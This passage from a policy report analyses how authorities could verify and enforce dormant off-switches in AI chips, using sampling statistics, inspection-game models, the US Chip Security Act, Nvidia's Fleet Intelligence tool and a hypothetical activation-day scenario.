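They also suggest testing about one in 1,000 finished devices at the factory. This would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. By the formula above, testing three in 1,000 would raise the chance to 95%.

A clean sample of 300 chips doesn't prove that every switch works. NAPPO, the North American plant-protection organisation, says that sampling for pests can likewise only show, with some level of confidence, that infestation is below a certain rate. It reports that inspectors commonly use 99% confidence for plants meant for planting and 80% to 95% for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers, presumably because a pest on a growing plant has more opportunity to spread. An authority might similarly accept less certainty about a small commercial fleet than about a military one.

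### Checks that miss

The sample sizes so far are for a check that always catches an altered chip. If a check catches one only half the time, the inspector needs to check twice as many chips, or about 598 if 1% are altered and 5,900 if 0.1% are.

This works only if each check succeeds or fails independently. Suppose instead that the inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that the method can detect this owner's alteration at all. If it can't, it will miss the alteration on every chip, so even checking all 100,000 would leave a 50% chance of finding nothing. This case is probably closer to reality, since a large owner would develop one way of disabling the switch and use it throughout the fleet. Applying two or three different methods to a few hundred chips would then be better than applying one method to thousands.

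The IAEA reduces the work by combining a quick test with a precise one. The quick test can be as simple as tipping a container to see whether it weighs roughly what it should. A thief can pass it by taking only a little from each item, but then has to steal from more items. If the thief can take no more than a fifth of each item unnoticed, stealing 1,500 kg means stealing from 375 items, and inspectors need to use the precise test on only 96. Combining tests may not reduce the work for chips. The owner who disconnected the switch passed every remote check and still had full use of each chip, so that owner did not have to alter more chips to pass the quick test.

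### Drawing the sample

The formula assumes that every altered chip is as likely to be sampled as any other, and that the owner can't interfere. The IAEA has inspectors select items at random from the facility's list and then find them. For chips, the owner should have to hand over the list before the draw, and the inspector should check the selected chips soon afterwards and confirm that each is the one listed. Otherwise the owner could use the delay to swap altered chips for intact ones.

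An owner could hide tampering by withholding only a few of the sampled chips. If 1% of chips are altered, a sample of 300 contains three altered chips on average. The owner could report those three as broken and let the inspector see the other 297. The inspector therefore shouldn't simply pick substitutes for unavailable chips, and should treat the check as unfinished until someone has accounted for the missing ones. Aarne and Petrie propose that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, and an inspector could examine them there first.

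How the owner distributes the altered chips among sites makes little difference if the inspector checks the same share of chips at each site. Suppose the 100,000 chips are split equally among five data centres and the inspector checks 60 in each. If all 1,000 altered chips are in one data centre, the chance of missing them is still about 5%. In one of the IAEA examples, a diverter spreads the theft over several groups of material. The inspectors have about a 30% chance of missing it in each of the two largest groups, but only a 4.4% chance of missing it in every group.

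Checking all 300 chips at one randomly chosen data centre would reduce travel, but if the altered chips were all at a single site, the inspector would miss them 80% of the time.

A sample large enough to detect tampering somewhere in the fleet may do little to deter a particular owner. Suppose the 100,000 chips are split equally among 100 owners, each of whom has altered ten. Checking three chips per owner would give a 95% chance of catching at least one owner, but only a 3% chance of catching any given one. In the earlier cost example, tampering was worthwhile if the chance of detection was below 6.3%, so each owner would still have a reason to tamper.

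Like remote checks, a random sample can't reveal chips missing from the register. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a low-tech way to build a register: countries report their chips, inspectors visit the data centres to count the chips, and security cameras show whether any leave. Another option is to monitor the factories and record chips as they are made. The paper favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because secret sites may be hard to find, whereas few companies make the chips.

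An inspector can also pick chips at random in the data centre and look them up in the register. If 5% of the chips on site are unlisted, 59 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. These checks can't find chips in a building the inspector doesn't know about. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations too, as they do with nuclear weapons technology.

### How often to check for accidental failures

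An emergency generator may fail while nobody is using it, and its owner finds out only at the next test or the next power cut. The standard way to model such standby equipment also suits a dormant switch that fails by accident. Suppose a share r of the working switches fails each year, and someone tests every chip every T years and repairs or replaces the faulty ones. The missing share rises from zero just after a test to about r × T just before the next, so on average it is about

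r × T / 2

If switches fail at a rate of 2% a year, yearly tests leave an average of 1% missing. Over longer periods, multiplying the rate by the time slightly overstates the loss, because a switch can't fail twice. The exact share missing after t years without a test is 1 − e^(−rt), where r is the annual failure rate. After five years, this is 9.5% rather than 10%.

| Interval between tests of every chip | Average share missing | Share missing just before the test |
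|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.003% | 0.005% |
| 3 months | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 1 year | 1% | 2% |
| 5 years | 4.8% | 9.5% |

The daily figure is a good argument for automatic self-tests, but only for faults they can detect. If the tests miss a fifth of faults, undetected faults will build up at 0.4% a year and affect about 2% of switches after five years, however often the tests run. The model also doesn't cover a bad production batch, whose switches may never have worked. The authority should therefore test chips soon after delivery as well as at regular intervals.

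These figures assume that someone tests every chip. Checking 300 of 100,000 chips and repairing the faulty ones leaves the other 99,700 unchanged. A sample can be used to estimate the failure rate, though not very precisely. If six of the 300 switches don't work, the best estimate for the fleet is 2%, but the true share could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

Accidental failures also make tampering harder to identify. Under the IAEA sampling plan, a single defect counts as detection. If 1% of an honest owner's switches have failed by accident, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, the same as if the owner had disabled them. The inspector could instead check whether the number of dead switches is too high. But distinguishing a fleet with 1% dead switches from one with 2%, with a 5% chance of error either way, would take roughly 1,550 checks. It would probably take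 less work to examine the dead switches for signs of tampering, or to run frequent self-tests that keep the number of accidental failures low.

### An owner who chooses when to tamper

The average of r × T / 2 holds only if failures occur at a steady rate. An owner could disable every switch the day after a yearly check, leaving none working until the next check. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) separates random failures from violations for this reason. In an inspection game, the inspector chooses when to check and the operator chooses when to cheat, each allowing for what the other might do.

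An inspection model that the mathematician Diamond published in 1982 reasonably fits tampering that leaves a lasting trace. The inspector makes one check during a fixed period and another at the end, and either will detect any earlier violation. The operator wants the longest possible time between a violation and its detection. For an off-switch, an activation order would fail during that time.

If the owner knows the date of the extra check in a five-year period, the best date for the inspector is halfway through. The owner can tamper at the start or just after the check, and either way has 2.5 years before the next one. If the date is secret, the inspector can shorten this time by choosing the date at random from the first 3.16 years, with later dates more likely than earlier ones. The expected wait until the next check is then at most 5/e years, or about 1.84, whenever the owner tampers.

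That advantage disappears if the owner can see the check happen and respond. Suppose the random date falls on average D years after the start. An owner who tampers at once has an expected delay of D years, and one who waits until just after the check has an expected delay of 5 − D. At least one of these is 2.5 years or more, so keeping the date secret doesn't help. Avenhaus and Krieger similarly find that fixed inspection dates are best in their continuous-time models where the operator can decide again after each check. An owner would surely notice an inspector opening servers, so this version is more realistic for physical inspection.

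Dividing the sample into smaller, more frequent rounds helps more. Suppose the inspector can check 300 chips a year and the owner alters 1% of the fleet just after a visit. With one annual visit, the inspector takes 12.6 months on average to find an altered chip. With 25 checks on the first of every month, each visit has a 22% chance of finding one, and the average falls to about 4.5 months. Checking single chips on random days would reduce it to four months. Monthly visits therefore provide nearly all the improvement, even though the owner knows every date.

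Surprise is much more valuable if the owner can undo the tampering before a visit, for example by restoring the approved firmware. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a game in which the inspector catches a violation only by inspecting in the same period. Suppose there are two quarters, one visit, and a penalty equal to what the owner gains from an undetected violation. An owner who knows which quarter the visit is in can violate in the other and never get caught. The inspector does best by visiting in the first quarter with a probability of one third, and otherwise in the second. Violating in the first quarter then earns the owner an average of 2/3 − 1/3, or one third of the full gain. Waiting also earns a third on average, because the owner can safely violate in the second quarter only if the visit has already happened.

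If the number of visits is fixed, an owner who counts them over a long idle period can tell when none remain. Von Stengel shows that an inspector who commits to a suitable random schedule can give the owner reason to obey the rules while any visits remain, but after the last one the owner can violate freely. An authority planning five visits over 20 quarters could avoid this by giving each quarter an independent 25% chance of a visit. It would still make five visits on average, though sometimes more, and the owner could never be sure that the last one had passed. Violating would then lose the owner money on average if the penalty was more than three times the gain.

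There is good field evidence that unpredictable visits work better, although it comes from fish markets. Chile bans the sale of hake every September, when the fish reproduces. For *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018) worked with the government to vary how often officials visited markets and how predictable the visits were. They measured the effect by sending people posing as shoppers to try to buy hake.

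Unpredictable visits reduced illegal fish sales much more than visits on a regular schedule. More frequent visits backfired, because sellers learned the officials' routine faster and became better at cheating. Some hid the fish, and others kept it on ice and claimed that it had been caught in August. An owner who can restore firmware before an inspection can hide tampering much as those sellers hid fish. A cut connection inside the chip is harder to hide, so the monthly visits in the example above should still help.

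The authority can combine several kinds of timing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns checks on AI developers, suggests combining regular reviews with reviews after particular events, and also considers unannounced spot checks. It notes that unannounced visits are already standard in nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and food hygiene. For dormant switches, regular self-tests could find accidental faults, and the authority could inspect small random samples for tampering. A repair or a political debate about issuing an activation order would be a sensible reason for an extra check.

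### When one detection affects the whole fleet

A larger penalty can make up for fewer checks. In von Stengel's game with five visits in 20 quarters, the owner's best expected result is 54% of the full gain if the penalty equals the gain, but 1.7% if the penalty is ten times the gain.

The number of chips the penalty covers matters just as much. Suppose the owner with 20,000 chips is considering altering 200 of them. As in the original cost example, tampering is worth $1,900 a chip after costs, and the penalty is $30,000 a chip. The table shows how many random checks would remove the financial reason to tamper.

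| Penalty after the inspector finds one altered chip | Chance of detection needed | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 for each altered chip in the sample | 6.3% for each altered chip | 1,267 |
| $30,000 for all 200 altered chips | 6.3% for at least one | 7 |
| $30,000 for all 20,000 chips in the fleet | 0.06% for at least one | 1 |

Under the first rule, the inspector has to check 6.3% of the fleet, because finding one altered chip brings no penalty for the other 199. Under the second, the first discovery leads to a search of the whole fleet and a penalty for every altered chip. Under the third, the owner risks $600 million to gain $380,000, so even a single check with a 1% chance of picking an altered chip is enough to deter tampering.

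These numbers are meant to deter tampering, and they are much too small to verify that the switches would work. If an owner tampers anyway, seven checks have a 93% chance of finding nothing. Verification would still take about 300 checks. The smaller numbers also assume that the authority can collect the penalty, which it may not be able to do from a state or a smuggler.

A fleet-wide penalty also makes mistakes expensive. *Imperfect inspection games over time* extends Diamond's model to inspections that can raise false alarms as well as miss violations. Suppose one in 1,000 checks of intact chips reports tampering. An honest owner who undergoes 300 checks then has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, and with $600 million at stake, the expected loss is about $155 million. Honest owners would have good reason to refuse such terms. Requiring a second, independent test of any suspect chip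 would reduce the chance of a false penalty to about 0.03% and the expected loss to $180,000. But the second test would not protect the owner if the same harmless scratch triggered both.

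## Who may check, and what follows when features are missing?

A sampling plan is of little use unless someone has the right to carry it out. As of early December 2026, no authority is known to have the right to test a dormant off-switch in an AI chip, and no government is known to require such a switch. The closest measure is the Chip Security Act, a US bill that deals with tracking where chips go.

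### The Chip Security Act

The bill has advanced in Congress but has not yet passed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*, which tracks its progress. Supporters then worked to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In July, the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that it was likely to go into the Senate's version, along with two other bills on chip exports to China. In August, Semafor reported that the White House opposed all three. By November the Senate version included them, and The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) described the administration as engaged on the details but not endorsing the bills.

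Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include the three bills in the final package. Unnamed sources told Eastland that the bills had changed very little. Congress still had to release the package and vote on it, so the Chip Security Act was not yet law, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

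*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a proposal by the bill's Republican sponsor, contains a full version of the text from 28 June. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern, such as a country under a US arms embargo. It need not be part of the chip. Periodic on-site audits would qualify, as would location checks over the network or regular statements from a US-based company that it still controls its chips and can account for all of them.

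The text does not itself require exporters to report tampering, but it allows the Secretary to include a reporting duty in the final rule. Companies would then have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export-control agency, when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. This would include cases with evidence that someone had tried to disable or spoof the mechanism. Companies would first get a reasonable time to verify or repair it. An owner who disconnected an off-switch but left the location check alone would probably not trigger this duty, because the chip would still be in the right place.

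The bill would not create an off-switch. Under its closing clauses, nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch", or location checks that involve physical changes to hardware. These clauses don't forbid off-switches outright, but the bill would give a Secretary little legal support for mandating one.

A later part of the bill, which is more relevant to tampering, would require the Secretary to assess ways of preventing it and estimate what it would cost to defeat each one at scale. That cost is c in the earlier inequality, so a good official estimate would be valuable. The first assessment would be due within two years of enactment, followed by one a year for three years. The Secretary could then require better mechanisms up to two years after completing an assessment. If the bill became law in December 2026, the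 first such requirement might not come until December 2030, and it would cover only chips exported from then on.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that under the committee's version BIS would need the equivalent of only ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. The office expects them to write regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. It does not list inspecting data centres abroad, and Transformer described the bureau's resources as extremely constrained in 2025. Companies would therefore have to do most of the checking, or BIS would have to take staff from other work.

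### The industry's objection and Foster's plan

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae. That objection is hard to accept for the bill as a whole, because counting servers during a site visit is neither new nor difficult. It is more reasonable for location checks over the network, although Representative Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The association's description would have been accurate if Congress had proposed a dormant off-switch.

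Foster's own plan is closer to an off-switch. In 2027, when his fellow Democrats will control the House, he intends to propose that anyone operating an advanced processor must have a licence for it, and that each processor must verify its licence before connecting. The check would apply from the first day, as with Petrie's renewable licence. But if a chip only had to verify a permanent licence once, the authority would have nothing to withhold later, so the licence would have to expire. And if "connecting" means going online, the rule would need a separate provision for data centres that never do.

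### What Nvidia's new checks would show

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which would supply evidence for Commerce Department audits. CBS News reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. That number is about 2.5% of what Nvidia shipped in 2023 alone.

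TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia's announcement gave no start date and did not explain how the company would establish location during audits. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* adds that Nvidia disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties.

According to NVIDIA (2026), the tool collects telemetry, compares firmware and settings across the fleet, and checks the firmware's integrity. Nvidia has published the source code so that customers can audit it. But a dishonest owner could run an altered copy, so the strongest evidence is whatever the GPU itself has signed. TecnoAndroid reports that the tool offers this cryptographic proof only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On older Hopper chips, such as the H100, it takes measurements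 without that proof. If Hopper chips had contained dormant switches, their owners would have had more time to tamper with them than owners of newer chips, and the tool would provide weaker evidence of the tampering.

The tool could be quite useful for a dormant feature in firmware, because replaced firmware should fail the integrity check. It could also show that a chip had vanished from the inventory. Comparing settings across the fleet would expose a few altered chips but not a fleet that the owner had altered uniformly. The chip with the disconnected switch would pass these checks too. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the tool only monitors GPUs and can't disable them.

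A visit after delivery can confirm that the chips arrived, which is useful against smugglers, but it can't reveal what an owner does in year 2. Even the count can be wrong. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that US prosecutors have accused a smuggling network of using replica servers to deceive inspectors and of diverting about $510 million of equipment to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Inspectors could guard against replicas by making each server answer a signed challenge while they watch, though that would not test an off-switch.

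### Who can get access to the chips

A seller can require access as a condition of business. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies in the region must enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. The seller also knows the approved design and already has engineers who repair the machines. But it has no contract with someone who bought the chips second-hand, and it risks losing revenue if it treats good customers as suspects. Customers also have reason to refuse, because usage data can reveal how busy they are and what kind of work they do. Tom's Hardware describes participation outside the partner scheme as voluntary and says Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. Foreign governments may also see the seller as an agent of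 its home country, as China's reaction to the H20 showed.

A domestic regulator can get a warrant, enter the building and fine the owner. It can keep trade secrets confidential under national law, and nobody can accuse it of violating sovereignty. But it is unlikely to search its own army's data centre at another country's request, and it may also protect a national AI company. The Chip Security Act would add nothing to domestic checks in the United States, because under the June text its requirements would not apply to chips inside the country.

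The exporting state can set conditions before a sale and refuse the next sale. The June text would let the Secretary verify the ownership and location of exported chips and keep a record of each chip's current user, which could become the central register that sampling requires. But US law can't give American inspectors access to a data centre in another country. They need the host government's consent, and a host may reasonably fear that they will learn about its companies or its military. Some countries also restrict sending data abroad, so the Secretary would have to propose how the rules could work there. An off-switch would raise a stronger objection than a location check, because the state sending the inspectors might also be able to shut down the chips.

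A treaty body would be easier to accept because no single government would control it, and it could examine every member's chips under the same rules. But it would have only the access members agreed to give, and its inspectors would include citizens of rival states. A chipmaker would hesitate to show these inspectors a full design, and an AI company would not want them near a running model. A supervised drill with a sealed test program would reveal much less, though the inspectors would still learn where the chip was.

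None of these bodies has everything an inspection needs, so a sensible arrangement might combine them. The treaty body could choose the chips at random, the host's regulator could provide entry, and the seller could supply the test equipment. Each would also see whether the others were doing their part. This suggestion is based on the strengths described above, and no such arrangement exists for AI chips.

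### An activation day

Suppose an authority has a register of 100,000 chips with dormant off-switches, and in year 5 it orders all of them to stop at noon. The order goes to the owners as well as the chips, and any owner whose chip keeps running must switch it off by hand within two hours. All the numbers are invented. By evening, the authority has sorted the chips like this:

| What the authority sees | Chips | First step |
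|---|---|---|
| A signed confirmation that the chip stopped | 92,000 | Compare with power readings, and inspect a sample |
| An answer, but the chip is still computing at noon | 1,500 | See whether the owner switches it off by hand |
| Silence from a site that the owner had declared offline | 2,000 | Visit, and deliver the order on a storage device |
| Silence that began months ago | 1,500 | Check storage, repair and disposal records |
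| Silence since noon, all in one data centre | 2,400 | Send an inspector the same day |
| Silence since noon, scattered among many sites | 600 | Question the owners, then visit a sample |

The 92,000 confirmations still need checking, because a disconnected switch can send a confirmation while its chip keeps running. At a site with 10,000 chips that draw 1,200 watts each, the chips alone use 12 megawatts. If 1,000 of them kept running, they would still draw about 1.2 megawatts, which an independent meter should show easily. If only 100 kept running, their 120 kilowatts could be hard to distinguish from the power used by cooling and other equipment. The authority would then need to inspect about 300 random chips to be fairly sure of finding one that was still running.

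Requiring owners to switch chips off by hand lets the authority distinguish a broken feature from an owner who refuses to comply. Suppose owners switch off 1,100 of the 1,500 chips within the two hours, and one company openly keeps the other 400 running. The authority can act against that company without proving tampering. The 1,100 chips that are off are no longer an urgent problem, so investigators can take their time with them.

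They might find that 900 of the 1,100 chips with failed switches came from one production batch and belonged to 30 owners. That looks like a factory fault. The other 200 belong to one owner with 2,000 chips. Elsewhere, only 1% of switches from the same batches failed, so this owner should have had about 20 failures, and 200 is far too many to be a coincidence. An electrical fault at the site might still explain them, so the authority should send a few of the chips for teardown before accusing anyone.

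Of the silent chips, the 2,400 in one data centre are the most urgent. Silence alone is ambiguous, but these chips all answered that morning and stopped answering when the order went out. Suppose the authority had thought there was a 5% chance that this owner would cut the connection on the day, and that an innocent outage of the whole site happens on one day in 200. The chance that the owner did it is then

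0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.005) ≈ 91%

If the authority had trusted the owner more and started from 1%, the answer would be 67%. Either figure would justify sending an inspector that evening, but not imposing a large fine. The order itself could also have caused the silence if a stopped chip can no longer send messages, so designers should make sure that stopped chips can still send them.

### What would justify a penalty

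The evidence the authority needs depends on what it accuses the owner of. To punish an owner for ignoring the order, the authority has to show that the owner received the order and that the chips were computing after the deadline. An inspector's observation and a meter reading would probably be enough, and the condition of the switch wouldn't matter.

Tampering is harder to prove. The authority would need to find physical damage or altered firmware that explains why the switch failed, and have a second laboratory confirm it. It would also need to show that the switch worked when the owner received the chip, because otherwise the owner could blame the factory. The best preparation is to test the chip at delivery, have both sides sign the results, and record every repair after that. Without these records from year 0 onward, even obvious damage in year 5 may not prove who caused it.

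Failing to report or to admit an inspector could be a separate offence, provided the owner had accepted those duties beforehand. The June text allows time to verify or repair a mechanism, which would be a fair model. An owner who reported a broken switch before the order should not be penalised for the fault, since punishing honest reports would encourage owners to hide failures.

Some measures don't require this level of proof. Delaying an owner's next chip delivery for a week does limited harm if the suspicion is wrong, whereas taking chips away or imposing a fleet-wide fine could ruin an innocent company.

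### The remaining ways to stop a chip

Inspection comes first when the owner allows it, because an inspector can switch off a machine as well as examine it. If the computation belongs to a cloud company's customer, the company can close the customer's account. That takes minutes and needs no off-switch, but it works only if the company knows who its customers are.

A seller can also withhold updates, repairs, partner status and new chips, but this works slowly. Suppose 5% of chips a year need a repair that only the seller can provide. Without support, 95% would still be running after one year, and 77% would after five years. The threat may persuade a company that plans to keep buying chips, but it would not stop a training run that finishes in three months.

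A power cut is much faster. The host government could order the utility to disconnect the site, and the chips would stop once the site's backup batteries and generators ran out. Everyone else who used the site, possibly including hospitals, would also lose service, so limiting the power supply may be better than cutting it completely. Restricting the network would shut out remote customers and make it hard to move a large model elsewhere, but a training run whose chips and data are all in one building could continue.

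Seizure is the most certain remedy and the hardest to reverse. It requires police or customs officers who can reach the chips, and a court may have to approve it. An exporting state can seize a shipment on its own territory but not chips already installed in another country.

The options for the 2,400 silent chips therefore depend mainly on where they are. If the data centre is in the authority's own country, officials can enter it that evening and cut the power if the owner resists. In a friendly country, the local regulator could do the same, perhaps after a few days of negotiation. If a rival state owns the data centre and refuses entry, the authority can withhold future chips and support, but it has to plan as if all 2,400 are still running.
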